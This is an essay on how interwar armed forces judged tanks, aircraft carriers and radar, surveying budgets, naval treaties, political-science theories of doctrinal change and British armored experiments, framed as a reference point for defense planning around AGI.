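# Interwar military innovation in armor, aircraft carriers and radar, and what it implies for defense judgments about AGI

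## The armed forces of 1919–1939 and how to judge their choices

The interwar period ran from the end of the First World War in November 1918 to the outbreak of the Second in September 1939, or December 1941 for the United States. In those years the armed forces of seven major powers (Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States) had to decide how much to rely on machines that had barely been used in the last war or had not existed then. The tank, the aircraft carrier and radar turned out to matter enormously, and some services recognized this earlier than others. The results of the Second World War make it fairly easy to tell which services judged well, but it is much harder to say how anyone could have told at the time.

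The interwar period has become a reference point for judgments about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Defense ministries must decide how far to reorganize around such systems before a great war has tested them, while rivals develop similar systems and older forces still need funding. Officers between the wars faced a roughly similar problem, and we now know how their choices turned out.

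### The machines in 1919

A tank is an armored vehicle on tracks that carries guns across ground where barbed wire and machine-gun fire stop infantry. Britain first sent tanks into battle in September 1916, and by the armistice the British and French had used them by the hundred. The heavy British tanks moved at about walking pace and broke down after a few days of hard use. An officer who in 1919 imagined sending columns of tanks fifty miles behind the enemy's front would have needed a vehicle that no army yet owned.

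An aircraft carrier is a ship with a flat deck where aircraft take off and land, so that a fleet can scout and strike far beyond the range of its guns. The US Navy historians Somogyi and Blanton note in *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2022) that Britain came out of the war as the only power with a carrier, and had two more under construction. The aircraft were light biplanes with small loads, and nobody knew whether they could sink a battleship that was moving and shooting back.

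Radar measures an aircraft's distance by sending out a pulse of radio waves and timing the echo. No armed force had it in 1919. A German engineer, Christian Hülsmeyer, had shown in 1904 that radio echoes could reveal a ship, but navies dropped the idea. In *Two Lectures*, the American military historian Williamson Murray (2002) credits Hugh Dowding, then head of research in the Royal Air Force (RAF), with funding the first British experiments in 1935. Britain already had a working air defense organization in 1918, which by Murray's account lacked only radar.

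Murray generally thinks the fighting of 1918 contained hints of nearly every major change of the next war, including carrier warfare and combined arms, the training of tanks, infantry, artillery, engineers and aircraft to fight as one force. Radar fits that view badly. Officers thinking about tanks and carriers were extrapolating from something they had seen, whereas before the mid-1930s an air force planning its defenses had no good reason to expect that radio would soon be able to detect bombers.

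### Money and treaties

Governments after 1918 wanted to spend less on arms. The war had multiplied Britain's national debt roughly tenfold, and France and Italy had extensive damage to repair. In the United States, the wartime boom gave way to a deep recession, and voters turned against President Woodrow Wilson's agenda, which included a 1919 proposal for more than 50 additional first-line warships. British Army spending fell from £974 million in 1918/19 to £45.4 million in 1922/23, and reached its interwar low of £35.9 million in 1932/33, during the Depression, according to *Interwar*, a book chapter on the British and Commonwealth armies. The same chapter disputes the popular idea that Britain simply disarmed. Defense took 2.9 percent of national output in 1927/28, not much below its share before 1914, and 2.7 percent in 1930/31.

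The best-known British constraint was a planning assumption that historians call the Ten-Year Rule. On August 15, 1919, the War Cabinet told the services to plan as if Britain and its empire would fight no major war for a decade. The rule had little effect on budgets until the mid-1920s. In 1928 Winston Churchill, then the finance minister, persuaded the government that the ten years should always begin from the present. The Cabinet dropped the rule in March 1932, after Japan had attacked Manchuria and Shanghai.

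The rule's forecast was more accurate than its reputation suggests. Britain went to war in September 1939, so the assumption of no major war for ten years was correct from August 1919 until September 1929, and wrong only for the rule's last two and a half years. Churchill also did not intend the rule to stop experiments. He wanted to let ideas develop and hold back mass production until the situation required it. This was a hedge, a limited investment that keeps an option open without giving up existing forces. The value of a hedge depends on how quickly it can be expanded, and Britain had trouble expanding when the money returned. Defense spending rose from 2.8 percent of national output in 1934–35 to 7.7 percent in 1938–39, which Engelsberg Ideas' *The fourth arm of defence* calls the largest peacetime increase in the country's economic history, yet factories ran short of skilled workers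 and machine tools.

The powers rearmed at different times. The figures below come from *Interwar*. Currencies in the 1930s were neither stable nor freely convertible, so the figures are comparable only within each row.

| Defense spending, in millions | 1932 | 1935 | 1938 | 1938 as a multiple of 1932 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany (reichsmarks) | 720 | 5,492 | 17,247 | 24.0 |
| Japan (yen) | 733 | 1,032 | 6,097 | 8.3 |
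| Soviet Union (rubles) | 4,034 | 8,174 | 23,200 | 5.8 |
| Britain (pounds) | 103.3 | 137.0 | 397.4 | 3.8 |
| Italy (lire) | 5,049 | 12,108 | 13,446 | 2.7 |
| France (francs) | 13,814 | 12,800 | 29,153 | 2.1 |
| United States (dollars) | 703 | 711 | 1,030 | 1.5 |

Germany's multiple is so large partly because Germany started from so little. The table is still a reason to be careful about crediting German results to cleverness alone or blaming American shortages on dull generals.

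Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty on February 6, 1922. It mainly limited capital ships, a navy's most powerful surface warships, which in this period were battleships and battlecruisers. The text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. With a few named exceptions, no signatory could start building a new one for ten years. The treaty set separate limits for carriers of 135,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 81,000 for Japan, and 60,000 each for France and Italy. It classed every carrier then built or being built as "experimental", so that its owner could replace it at any age. It also let each power convert two capital ships otherwise due for scrapping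 into carriers of up to 33,000 tons.

Somogyi and Blanton point out that this encouraged navies with money for a large ship to build a carrier, because the battleship allowance was mostly full and the carrier allowance mostly empty. The big American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* and Japan's *Akagi* all began as battlecruisers. A navy that built carriers in the 1920s therefore did not necessarily believe in them.

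The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936. It also closed a gap in the Washington treaty, whose definition of a carrier covered only ships above 10,000 tons. Japan had started a smaller carrier, *Ryūjō*, in 1929. The new definition, in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, included any carrier "whatever its displacement". Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty system, which lapsed two years later.

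Germany's limits were far harsher. The Treaty of Versailles (Nuremberg Trials Project, *Part V. Military, Naval and Air Clauses*, 1919) cut the army to 100,000 men, including at most 4,000 officers. It dissolved the General Staff, banned the manufacture and import of tanks and armored cars, and prohibited an air force. German units on maneuvers used motor cars covered with plywood to represent tanks.

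### Early, late and calibrated

A service was "early" with a technology if it had usable equipment, and people trained to fight with it, before the campaign that required it. It was "late" if the campaign came first. Either judgment can be made only in hindsight, because it depends on when the later war made the technology necessary.

Calibration means holding confidence, and committing resources, in proportion to the evidence available at the time. One can assess it without knowing who won. An officer who wanted to scrap every battleship and build carriers in 1922 was right about the warfare of 1942, but the aircraft of 1922 did not justify his certainty. Conversely, a judgment that looks foolish in hindsight may have been well calibrated. *Patterns of military innovation in the interwar period* (1996) opens with a 1907 test in which the US Army's Quartermaster Department found twelve automobiles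 unsatisfactory as a replacement for its standard transport. That may have been a sound conclusion about those twelve automobiles, but it would have been a bad judgment if the department had then refused to test later ones.

Many arguments about who was "ahead" also fail to distinguish between having a technology, having a doctrine for it, and having enough of it. Doctrine is the way of fighting that a service accepts and teaches. In the 1920s, Germany was developing a doctrine of mobile war with dummy tanks made of plywood. In late 1923, officers at the US Naval War College played a game in which the American side had five carriers, while the real fleet had only an experimental one converted from a coal ship. American war games had also suggested by 1921 that a Pacific campaign would need refueling and resupply at sea, but for most of the period the Navy had no money to develop the idea.

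Historians use "military innovation" to mean a major change in how a service fights, including its organization and doctrine as well as its equipment. Such a change can do harm as well as good. Even when equipment has been counted, the totals can be hard to compare. *Interwar* lists 3,890 German armored vehicles in September 1939 and 146 British ones, but the British figure appears to leave out about a thousand light tanks, while the German figure includes many light vehicles. A force can also have enough armor without most of its units being armored. According to Murray, the panzer (armored) divisions that broke the French front in 1940 made up less than a tenth of the German forces.

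A service can do harm by committing to something that does not work, as well as by neglecting something that does. The RAF's bomber force and the US Army Air Corps (the army's air arm) were forward-looking, but they built their plans around long-range bombing of the enemy's economy. In Murray's judgment, this left them unable to do reconnaissance or support troops properly when the war began. In 1943, American bombers flying deep into Germany without escort lost 60 aircraft in each of two raids on the town of Schweinfurt. William Moffett, the admiral who did most to build American carrier aviation, also championed the rigid airship, one of the period's failed technologies, and died when one crashed in 1933.

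Suppose a new weapon has probability *p* of proving decisive. A service loses *N* if it neglects the weapon and it proves decisive, and wastes *W* if it commits to the weapon and it does not. Committing is the better bet when *p* × *N* exceeds (1 − *p*) × *W*, or when *p* is greater than *W* / (*N* + *W*). If the loss from neglect would be four times the waste, the threshold is one in five. A service that sensibly bets on weapons just above that threshold will be wrong nearly four times out of five, and its record will look foolish to anyone who counts the failures. When budgets are tight, *W* rises because the money comes out of forces that already work, so caution becomes more reasonable. Real staffs could not put numbers on any of this, but they could buy a few machines and try them, which costs far less than *W* and improves the estimate of *p*.

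### Judging without the ending

Knowing how the war went distorts all these assessments. Murray observes that historians tend to start from a famous result, such as Germany's crossing of the Meuse in May 1940 or the American victory at Midway in 1942, and trace backward the decisions that led to it. This leaves out the arguments, the accidents and the options not chosen. After watching one German tank experiment, Gerd von Rundstedt, a future field marshal, told the armor pioneer Heinz Guderian that it was all nonsense. The remark seems funny now because we know that German armor succeeded in 1940.

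The defeat of 1940 is also weaker evidence about interwar choices than it looks. In the first half of that year Britain and France together produced 1,412 tanks to Germany's 558. *Interwar* reports a consensus among historians that, judged on equipment alone, the Allies had enough to avoid defeat. If that is right, the outcome of the six weeks of fighting depended heavily on plans, command and luck, and France's collapse is not a fair measure of twenty years of French and British procurement. Gibbs, the official historian of British rearmament, found in *Grand Strategy* that prewar plans forecast the opening months in northwestern Europe fairly well but bore no relation to Germany's conquest of western Europe or Japan's advance across Southeast Asia. He also conceded that he was to some extent looking at the 1930s through the eyes of a later generation, which he thought unavoidable.

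Peacetime soldiers also had the excuse of being out of practice. Murray borrows the British historian Michael Howard's comparison to a surgeon who must stop operating for twenty or thirty years, read books and practice on rubber dummies, and then go back to live patients. Nobody would expect good results at once. Murray therefore sets a modest standard. Military leaders will always get part of the answer wrong, and their task is to get it less wrong than their opponents and then adapt faster.

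That is a sensible aim for a general, but it still judges choices by how the war went. To assess calibration, we need to know what trials a service ran, what it could see abroad, and whether a bad result could change its plans. Sometimes this evidence is enough to show that a service judged badly. Between 1940 and 1942, American air leaders could study the Battle of Britain, which showed that bombers suffer badly where the defender's fighters are strong. Murray finds that they judged the lesson irrelevant to American air power. We can call that a poor use of evidence without knowing about the later bomber losses over Schweinfurt.

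### The Murray and Millett project

The fullest comparison of these choices across countries is *Military Innovation in the Interwar Period* (1996), edited by Murray and his fellow historian Allan Millett. In the early 1990s Andrew Marshall, who directed the Defense Department's Office of Net Assessment, a small staff that studies long-term military competition, asked them to examine how military organizations had innovated between the wars or failed to. The book has chapters on armored warfare, amphibious landings, strategic bombing, close air support, carriers, submarines and radar, and most of them compare three countries.

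Comparing countries is a strength of the book's design. British, French and German officers all knew about the tank, so differences in what they made of it must come from money, geography, politics or the organizations themselves, rather than from the idea alone. Rival theories of military change differ on which of these matters most. The book's weakness is its choice of subjects. All seven mattered in the Second World War, and no chapter is about a technology that came to nothing. The book therefore shows what neglect looked like, but it is less helpful on how someone in 1925 could have told that carriers would matter and airships would not.

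Marshall had a practical reason to ask. In the 1970s his office had noticed that Soviet military writers believed a period of major change in warfare had begun, and that observation led to the Office of Net Assessment's *The Military-Technical Revolution* (1992). If the Soviets were right, American officers were in the same position as their predecessors in the 1920s. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *A Ten-Year Rule for Defense Planning* (2001) also drew on the interwar years, using the British rule as a reference point for American planning after the Cold War. In 2005 RAND published a history of military motorization and mechanization that had begun as background for a US Joint Forces Command project. Comparisons with the interwar years were thus well established before anyone in defense had to think seriously about AGI. Murray, who did as much as anyone to establish them, had doubts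 about using the period as a model. He told officers in 2002 that technical change in the 1920s and 1930s was fairly steady and came just after a great war had made clear which questions to ask. He thought the decades before 1914, when new technology was remaking civilian life as well as armies, might be the closer match.

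## Theories of how armed forces change doctrine in peacetime

Since the 1980s, political scientists have offered several explanations of why armed forces that knew about the same weapons planned to use them so differently, drawing many of their cases from the interwar years. They generally agree that most services will resist new doctrine most of the time, because an armed force spends years training large numbers of people to act in the same way under fire, and a new doctrine requires everyone to replace familiar methods with ones nobody has practiced. The theories differ over who or what overcomes this resistance.

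### Civilian intervention

The modern debate begins with Barry Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), which compares Britain, France and Germany between the wars and sorts doctrines by their aim. An offensive doctrine aims to destroy the enemy's forces, a defensive one to deny the enemy what he wants, and a deterrent one to punish him for trying to get it. Any of the three can endanger the state if it does not serve the government's foreign policy or has not kept up with new technology and new enemies.

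Posen then works out what a service would choose if everyone left it alone. Attacking reduces uncertainty, because the attacker picks the time and place and can follow a rehearsed plan, while the defender has to improvise. Offensive operations are also complicated, which helps to justify a larger budget. The service would want to keep politicians away from its plans, and it would prefer the doctrine it already has, because a new one makes its senior officers' knowledge less valuable. When a new weapon arrived, the service would usually fit it into the old way of fighting. Posen therefore expects a doctrine that is offensive, slow to change and poorly connected to foreign policy.

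Defeat can break this pattern, and so can civilian intervention. As a foreign threat grows, political leaders start examining military plans they had previously ignored. They rarely know enough to write a doctrine themselves, so they look for a "maverick", an officer with unconventional ideas who will work with outsiders against his own service's preferences. Posen explained Britain's turn to fighter defense in the 1930s largely in this way, although historians dispute who deserves the credit. According to the publisher's summary of his work, he found overall that balance of power theory, in which states respond to the strength of their rivals, is more useful than a theory based on the habits of organizations.

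If he is right, major changes should cluster in years of rising danger, civilians should push for change before generals do, and reformers should depend on political patrons. It would be evidence against his theory if a service transformed itself in quiet years without outside pressure, or if a government saw a mortal threat and left doctrine unchanged.

The political scientist Elizabeth Kier thinks that France in the 1930s had such a government. In her chapter of Peter Katzenstein's *The Culture of National Security* (1996), she notes that French war plans were offensive until 1929, when they became clearly defensive. This was four years before Hitler took power and seven years before German troops returned to the Rhineland. French leaders also drew opposite conclusions from the same weakness. According to an official report in the early 1920s, France had to attack because Germany, with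 its larger population and industry, would win a long war. A decade later, the accepted view was that France could win only a long war, so it had to stay on the defensive until its allies could help. Kier infers that a state's relative power does not determine its choice of doctrine.

Posen could reply, as he argues in his account of the French case, that France needed British help and that a defensive doctrine would keep it from looking aggressive in London. Kier finds no evidence that either government worried about this. France was willing to annoy Britain over money and the occupation of the Ruhr, and it designed its war plans to draw the Germans into Belgium, where they would threaten the British Isles. French leaders may also have been anticipating Germany's revival, but that is a poor explanation for a change in 1929 because, by Kier's account, they had worried about German power since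 the peace negotiations of 1919.

The part of the theory about mavericks also fits the French case poorly. In the mid-1930s Charles de Gaulle, then a little-known officer, took his proposal for an armored force to the politician Paul Reynaud. His reputation within the army collapsed, and the High Command dropped him from the promotion list.

Some evidence also casts doubt on the claim that services always want bigger budgets and offensive plans. In 1936 the French chief of staff, Maurice Gamelin, asked for nine billion francs, and the left-wing Popular Front government added another five billion. British civilians also had to press their service chiefs to ask for more money. The British Army was short of money, knew about mobile armored warfare and faced little civilian interference, so on Posen's reasoning it had good reason to promote an offensive doctrine, but Kier observes that it adopted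 a defensive one. This evidence weakens the claim about what services prefer more than the claim that civilians who feel threatened can force change.

### Change from within

In *Winning the Next War* (1991), Stephen Rosen argues that armies and navies can respond to a changed strategic situation rather than prepare for the last war, provided that their own senior officers lead the response. He compares a service to a small political community whose branches, such as infantry and cavalry in an army or gunnery officers and aviators in a navy, compete over what the service is for.

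Change starts when senior officers whom the established branches already respect propose a "new theory of victory". The Strategy Bridge's *Interwar Airpower, Grand Strategy, and Military Innovation* quotes Rosen's definition of this as "an explanation of what the next war will look like". The officers turn the theory into tasks that units can practice. They must then create a route to high rank for people who are good at those tasks.

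Promotion makes a change in doctrine last. A talented lieutenant who sees that only gunnery officers become admirals has a strong reason to leave aviation. If aviators can reach high rank, some of them will eventually sit on the boards that choose ships, write doctrine and promote other aviators. Relying on promotion also makes peacetime change slow. If an officer needs 25 years to rise from his first commission to admiral, a branch that opened in 1921 would have no admirals who began their careers in it until 1946, unless it promoted them unusually fast. Before then, it would depend on older officers who transferred in.

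Rosen gives civilians a smaller role than Posen does. A minister can protect reforming officers and find money for them, but he cannot easily make a service believe in a new kind of war. A maverick who appeals to politicians for support may even discredit his idea among the colleagues who would have to carry it out, as more or less happened to de Gaulle.

If this theory is right, new ideas should come from well-regarded insiders, and career paths should change before the new force reaches full size. A lasting major change that ministers imposed on hostile senior officers would count against the theory, as would a service that remade itself in three or four years of peace without new career paths. It is easy to call an officer "respected" once his cause has won, so promotion board records are a better test of his standing because they date from before the outcome.

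However, a service can follow all of Rosen's steps and still prepare for the wrong war, because the steps do not ensure that its theory of victory is correct. The American bomber officers also had a theory of victory.

### Culture and the French conscript

Kier's own explanation has two stages, and she illustrates both with France's 1928 decision to cut compulsory service to one year. The first stage is domestic politics. Governments often care more about who controls armed force at home than about foreign armies. The French Left feared that long-serving soldiers would obey reactionary officers against the Republic. The Right wanted long service because it doubted that briefly trained conscripts would put down a revolt. Both sides accepted that a year was enough to teach a man to use his weapon, and their quarrel was about obedience. A center-left coalition won the 1924 election and shortened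 the term within a few years.

The second stage is the army's organizational culture, meaning, for Kier, the assumptions and values its members share and use to interpret their situation. French officers believed that only soldiers with years of service could attack. General Eugène Debeney wrote that the mass of reservists the system produced would "only be good for the second echelon". After the government imposed one-year service, the High Command concluded that it had to fight defensively, and the war plans changed the following year. The army explicitly linked the new plans to the length of service rather than to German strength.

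Kier argues that French officers had a choice. They had the money for armored forces and knew what the Germans were doing, and no minister had ordered them to stay on the defensive. The slaughter of the First World War had not settled the matter either. French generals argued through most of the 1920s over whether frontier fortifications should stop an invasion or serve as a base for attacking Germany. Marshal Ferdinand Foch, who had commanded the Allied armies in 1918, warned that building "a Wall of China" would commit France to defeat. In Kier's view, the army adopted a defensive doctrine for other reasons and used the lessons of Verdun to justify it.

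Arguments from culture can easily become circular. If we infer an army's defensive culture only from its defensive doctrine, the culture can't explain the doctrine. Kier therefore studies culture separately, through academy courses, training manuals, military journals and the treatment of officers with unacceptable opinions. We can then ask whether services that faced the same constraint reacted differently, in line with beliefs they already held. In Britain, where the parties broadly agreed about the army's place in society, she expects each service's culture to matter more than party politics. Her book *Imagining War* (1997) extends the argument to Britain.

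Kier's theory would be weaker if services with very different beliefs had adopted the same doctrine soon after meeting the same threat, or if officers had readily abandoned a cherished assumption after a bad exercise. The historian Douglas Porch objects in *Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940* that Britain and France lost because they executed their doctrines badly, not because of the doctrines themselves. If he is right, Kier has not explained the defeat, but her account of why the plans changed in 1929 could still be correct.

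### Rivalry between services

A service may also change because it fears losing a mission, and its funding, to another service. In *The politics of innovative military doctrine*, Owen Coté (1996) tested this idea on two generations of American submarine-launched nuclear missiles. The US Navy developed both Polaris (in service from 1960) and Trident II (from 1990) when national leaders feared that a Soviet attack could destroy the Air Force's land-based nuclear weapons. Both missiles offered a better alternative to the bombers and land-based missiles of their day, but only Polaris led to an innovative change in nuclear doctrine.

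Coté attributes the difference to relations between the two services. The Navy developed Polaris to compete with the Air Force's weapons during a period of intense rivalry, and the land-based forces then became harder to destroy. By the time of Trident II, cooperation between the services had become institutionalized. The Navy presented its missile as a complement to the land-based force, which did not become harder to destroy. Comparing two similar weapons under a similar threat is a sensible way to isolate the effect of rivalry, although Coté acknowledges that the link is somewhat weaker in the Trident case.

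He also concludes that civilian leaders can deliberately use competition between the services. This gives them a useful role that requires little military expertise. A minister who cannot judge between two weapons can still avoid giving one service a permanent monopoly.

If rivalry drives change, interwar services should have innovated fastest where another service was threatening to take over the mission, and slowest where a settlement had divided the work. Cases where services innovated by cooperating count against this theory. Around 1980, for example, the US Air Force agreed to attack enemy reserves before they reached the front, in support of a new US Army doctrine. Rivalry might also block change, if one service controls equipment that another needs and does not want to buy it. Two missile programs from a rich country in the nuclear age are weak evidence of which effect was stronger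 in the 1920s, when most services were fighting over shrinking budgets.

### Money and organizational capital

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz focuses more on which states adopt a new way of fighting than on who invents it. He argues that adoption depends on financial requirements and organizational capital. The financial requirements depend on how much each unit costs and whether civilian industry already makes the underlying technology. Organizational capital is a service's capacity to absorb disruptive change. Horowitz judges it by whether a service spends on experiments, defines its main task broadly, and is young enough to have accumulated few groups able to block a reform.

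The combination of requirements should determine how an innovation spreads. Rich states will adopt one that is expensive but fits existing organizations, while young and flexible organizations will have an advantage in adopting one that is cheap but disruptive, even when they are poor. Carrier warfare was both expensive and disruptive, because a navy had to acquire large ships and specialized aircraft, train aviators, give them authority and reorganize the fleet around them. Horowitz would therefore expect few navies to master it, and the rest to look for a cheaper way to counter carriers or rely on an ally that had them.

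A poor and rigid navy that built an effective carrier force early would be evidence against the theory, as would a rich and flexible navy that never managed to build one. The theory fits best after somebody has shown that the innovation works. Before 1939 no one had tested carriers or armored divisions against a first-class opponent, so services had to decide what was worth copying as well as whether they could afford it.

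The financial half of the argument is still a useful check on every other theory. German defense spending rose 24-fold between 1932 and 1938, while American spending rose by only half. Before we attribute a gap between two armies to civilian intervention or culture, we should ask how much of it would have remained with equal budgets.

### Grissom's review and its gaps

In 2006 Adam Grissom published a widely read survey of this literature, *The future of military innovation studies*. As Stuart Griffin (2017) explains in *Military Innovation Studies*, Grissom identified four schools, which emphasized civil-military relations, rivalry between services, rivalry within a service, and culture. He mainly complained that all four mostly described change as coming from the top. He wanted more research on change that begins among units in the field and moves upward or sideways.

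The German 88-millimeter gun, for example, became an antitank weapon without a minister or a general with a new theory of victory being responsible. Engineers began designing it in 1928 to shoot down aircraft. German crews used it against tanks in the Spanish Civil War and later did so on a much larger scale, although a 1937 army review of antitank weapons had dismissed it for that purpose.

Griffin reports that research on such improvisation grew quickly during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. Some studies found that a clever local solution can reduce the pressure on the wider organization to learn. The gap that Grissom identified is probably less serious for the interwar years, because peacetime units have no enemy to show them what is wrong. Large exercises were the nearest substitute, and a theory limited to ministers and generals may miss what junior officers learned in those exercises.

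Scholars have kept adding schools of thought, and a survey in Small Wars Journal counts seven, including one that stresses leadership. Two problems remain that matter for judging the interwar services. First, much of the literature has counted a change as an innovation only if it made a force more effective, which removes most of the failures from the sample. Kendrick Kuo has since proposed a theory of innovations that do harm. Second, as Sickler argues in a dissertation on military technology, existing approaches tend either to minimize technology's importance or to separate it from the social process of innovation. Yet whether an officer's skepticism was reasonable often depended on technical facts, such as whether an engine was reliable or an aircraft could carry a heavy enough bomb.

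### Telling the theories apart

Several of these theories can be true of the same event. A minister who backs a reforming admiral fits both Posen and Rosen. The case supports Posen if the minister acted first and the admiral had little support among his colleagues, and Rosen if the admiral had already won over much of the navy and the minister merely protected him. Evidence for Coté's mechanism would be another service trying to take the mission shortly before the change. For Kier's, we would look for officers refusing to consider an option they knew about and could afford.

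The speeds in the table are rough inferences from each mechanism. They are still useful, because a change that took three years probably had a different main cause from one that took twenty.

| Theory | Who starts change | Who blocks it | How fast it moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian intervention (Posen) | Political leaders alarmed by a foreign threat, often with a maverick officer | The service, which protects its autonomy and existing doctrine | Slowly in safe years, then within a few years as danger rises |
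| Change from within (Rosen) | Respected senior officers with a new theory of victory | Established branches that control promotion | Over roughly a generation, as new specialists gain rank |
| Service culture (Kier) | Politicians who change the army for domestic reasons, and officers who interpret the change | Officers whose beliefs rule out workable options | Plans can change in a year or two; beliefs take much longer |
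| Rivalry between services (Coté) | A service trying to win or keep a mission | Services that have agreed to divide the work | Quickly while the competition lasts, then slowly |
| Capacity to adopt (Horowitz) | States with enough money and organizational capital to copy a leader | High costs, and groups inside old organizations that would lose influence | Quickly if cheap and easy to absorb, slowly if expensive and disruptive |

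## British tanks: early experiments and a tank-heavy army

Most of these theories are about why armed forces fail to change. The British Army fits them poorly because it changed early and still fought badly. In 1927 it formed the world's first armored brigade, and Megargee (2000), in *The Army Before Last*, judges that in the early 1930s the army was far ahead of any other in armored forces and doctrine. Yet in the Libyan desert in 1941, British armored brigades fought separately, often without enough infantry and artillery, and some lost most of their tanks within a week.

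### The tank advocates

J. F. C. Fuller, who had been chief of staff of the Tank Corps in the First World War, made the most radical British case for the tank. In a prizewinning 1919 essay, he compared tanks to warships that would sail out from fortified supply bases and hunt down enemy fleets. He expected infantry, cavalry and artillery to become insignificant, and small professional tank armies to replace the conscript masses of 1914–18. He even thought tanks could police the empire. He was right that a mechanized force might one day cover a hundred miles in twenty-four hours and cut an enemy off from his supplies. But as Megargee notes, he reasoned from analogies and historical examples rather than data, and he overrated what tanks could do alone. He also treated opponents with contempt, which made it harder to persuade officers whose branches he expected to disappear.

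Basil Liddell Hart, an infantry officer who became a newspaper's military correspondent, made these ideas famous. He borrowed heavily from Fuller, although he gave other arms a larger role. In the 1930s he also argued for "limited liability", a strategy in which Britain would blockade and bomb Germany and leave the land fighting to France. Megargee points out that an army with no part in a European land war had little need for the armored force Liddell Hart was promoting. Percy Hobart, who transferred to the Tank Corps in 1923, had more influence on how tank units trained, because he commanded them. He expected faster tanks, self-propelled guns and bombers to let an armored force advance beyond the range of ordinary artillery.

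Few officers went as far as Fuller. In Megargee's account, the largest group accepted that trench warfare had raised tactical problems but wanted to solve them within their own branches, and they distrusted mechanization until the late 1920s. A smaller group wanted new tactics that kept tanks, infantry and artillery in balance. This group predicted the next war most accurately, but the radicals got most of the publicity.

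### The Experimental Mechanized Force

George Lindsay, a tank officer who had commanded armored cars in Iraq, proposed a "Mechanical Force" in 1924. The war minister, Laming Worthington-Evans, approved the idea late in 1925, and George Milne, who became the army's professional head in February 1926, was responsible for carrying it out. On April 22, 1927, Liddell Hart accused the army in print of breaking its promise. Six days later the War Office announced a force with a tank battalion, an armored car company, artillery, engineers and an infantry battalion with 36 machine guns, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Experiments* (1927). Fuller turned down command of the force because the War Office would not give him extra staff, and Robert Collins, an infantryman, took the post instead.

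The force assembled on Salisbury Plain in May. Its tank battalion had 45 Vickers Mediums, which had revolving turrets and could approach 30 miles an hour on roads. Armored cars and tankettes scouted, the machine gunners rode in half-tracks and six-wheeled trucks, and some of the artillery was self-propelled. This looks more like a small combined-arms force, though Megargee describes it as the all-armor force that Lindsay wanted.

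In an exercise that year, Collins's force faced an infantry division and a cavalry brigade that started 35 miles away and were trying to reach high ground near Andover. His fast vehicles slipped past the cavalry, covered 40 miles and seized bridges for the rest of the force. Armored cars, tanks and low-flying aircraft then attacked the enemy column. That night the mechanized side camped while its opponents kept marching. Scouts saw them move but had no radio, and the motorcycle carrying their report broke down. By the time Collins heard the news, half the column had crossed the River Avon. Part of it reached the objective the next day and won the exercise, although Collins had surrounded it.

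Afterward Collins discussed how vulnerable his vehicles were to antitank guns and artillery. The General Staff criticized the force for poor coordination and for attacking without enough supporting fire. British armor showed much the same faults in 1941.

In November 1928 Worthington-Evans told Parliament that the force's units would disperse. "This force fulfilled its purpose," he said (Hansard 1928), and two new groups of mechanized units would extend the experiment. Tank enthusiasts protested loudly, but Megargee finds that the army never meant to stop experimenting. Milne also rejected a proposal that year for a full armored division, which would have forced him to disband units the empire needed for an untried formation. Megargee thinks he was right at that stage. So far the army's judgment looks well calibrated, since it had funded a modest trial, found real problems and kept its existing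 forces.

### The infantry and guns drop out

Later trials had fewer supporting arms than the first. In 1929 Charles Broad, another tank officer, wrote the War Office's first manual on armored warfare. He warned that fixed antitank guns would always be more powerful than the guns on tanks, and that attacks on prepared defenses needed covering fire. Yet he gave five pages to armored brigades attacking independently and half a page to attacks alongside infantry and cavalry. In 1931 he commanded an experimental brigade of three tank battalions and a battalion of machine-gun carriers, with no supporting arms. He used the new radios to direct the whole brigade through thick fog from his own tank.

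The army probably had a practical reason for leaving the other arms out. The force of 1927–28 had ended up with 280 vehicles of fifteen designs, which moved at different speeds and could cross different kinds of ground, and nobody had worked out how to keep them together. A brigade of tracked vehicles was much easier to control, but it was a poor way to learn how tanks and infantry should cooperate.

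The army established a permanent Tank Brigade in late 1933 and put Hobart in command. He trained it in a loose formation ten miles square that could cover about 60 miles a day, again without infantry or artillery. Planners assumed that artillery could not keep up with raids deep behind enemy lines, and they counted on the RAF to replace it. In the 1920s the RAF had promised the army only eight squadrons, although its own chief agreed that an expeditionary force would need 25 to 30.

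In a September 1934 exercise, the army combined the brigade with motorized infantry and artillery in a "Mobile Force" under Lindsay, whose task was to raid targets behind an infantry division. Lindsay wanted to advance in mixed columns, but Hobart refused to split up his tanks. Under the revised plan, the infantry drove 50 miles by night and seized crossings over a canal, where aircraft bombed them as they waited for the tanks. By the time the tanks arrived, the force had lost surprise, and the umpires ruled that it must retreat. Lindsay had no staff of his own, and some officers from his two brigades were at odds. General John Burnett-Stuart had also biased the exercise against the Mobile Force, partly to restore the morale of troops whom Hobart's tanks had been beating.

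The failure ruined Lindsay's reputation, while Burnett-Stuart praised Hobart. Lindsay by then wanted an armored division of all arms, but the failure was weak evidence against mixed forces because the trial was unfair and the staff had never worked together. The exercises of these years also lacked minefields, demolished bridges and other antitank obstacles, which would have shown why tanks need engineers and infantry.

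### Infantry tanks and cruisers

In 1935 the army settled on two kinds of armored unit. Tank brigades would support infantry assaults with slow, heavily armored "infantry tanks". Light tanks and faster "cruiser" tanks would go to mobile divisions built around former cavalry regiments, which were supposed to scout, screen the army and attack flanks. Megargee attributes the split to bargaining between branches as much as to doctrine. The General Staff knew that horsed cavalry was obsolete, but cavalry officers were too influential for it to abolish their regiments, so it gave the regiments vehicles instead. Most armies entered the war with a similar division of roles, but Britain was slower to abandon it.

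Both branches had reasons to neglect support. According to Megargee, Tank Corps officers thought the tank could perform any mission alone, while cavalry officers saw it as a sort of armed horse. Both believed in small, fast forces striking an enemy's flank, a belief HistoryNet traces partly to a mounted attack at Beersheba in 1917. The Ottoman defenders there had left their rifle sights set for long range, so many of their bullets passed over the attackers' heads.

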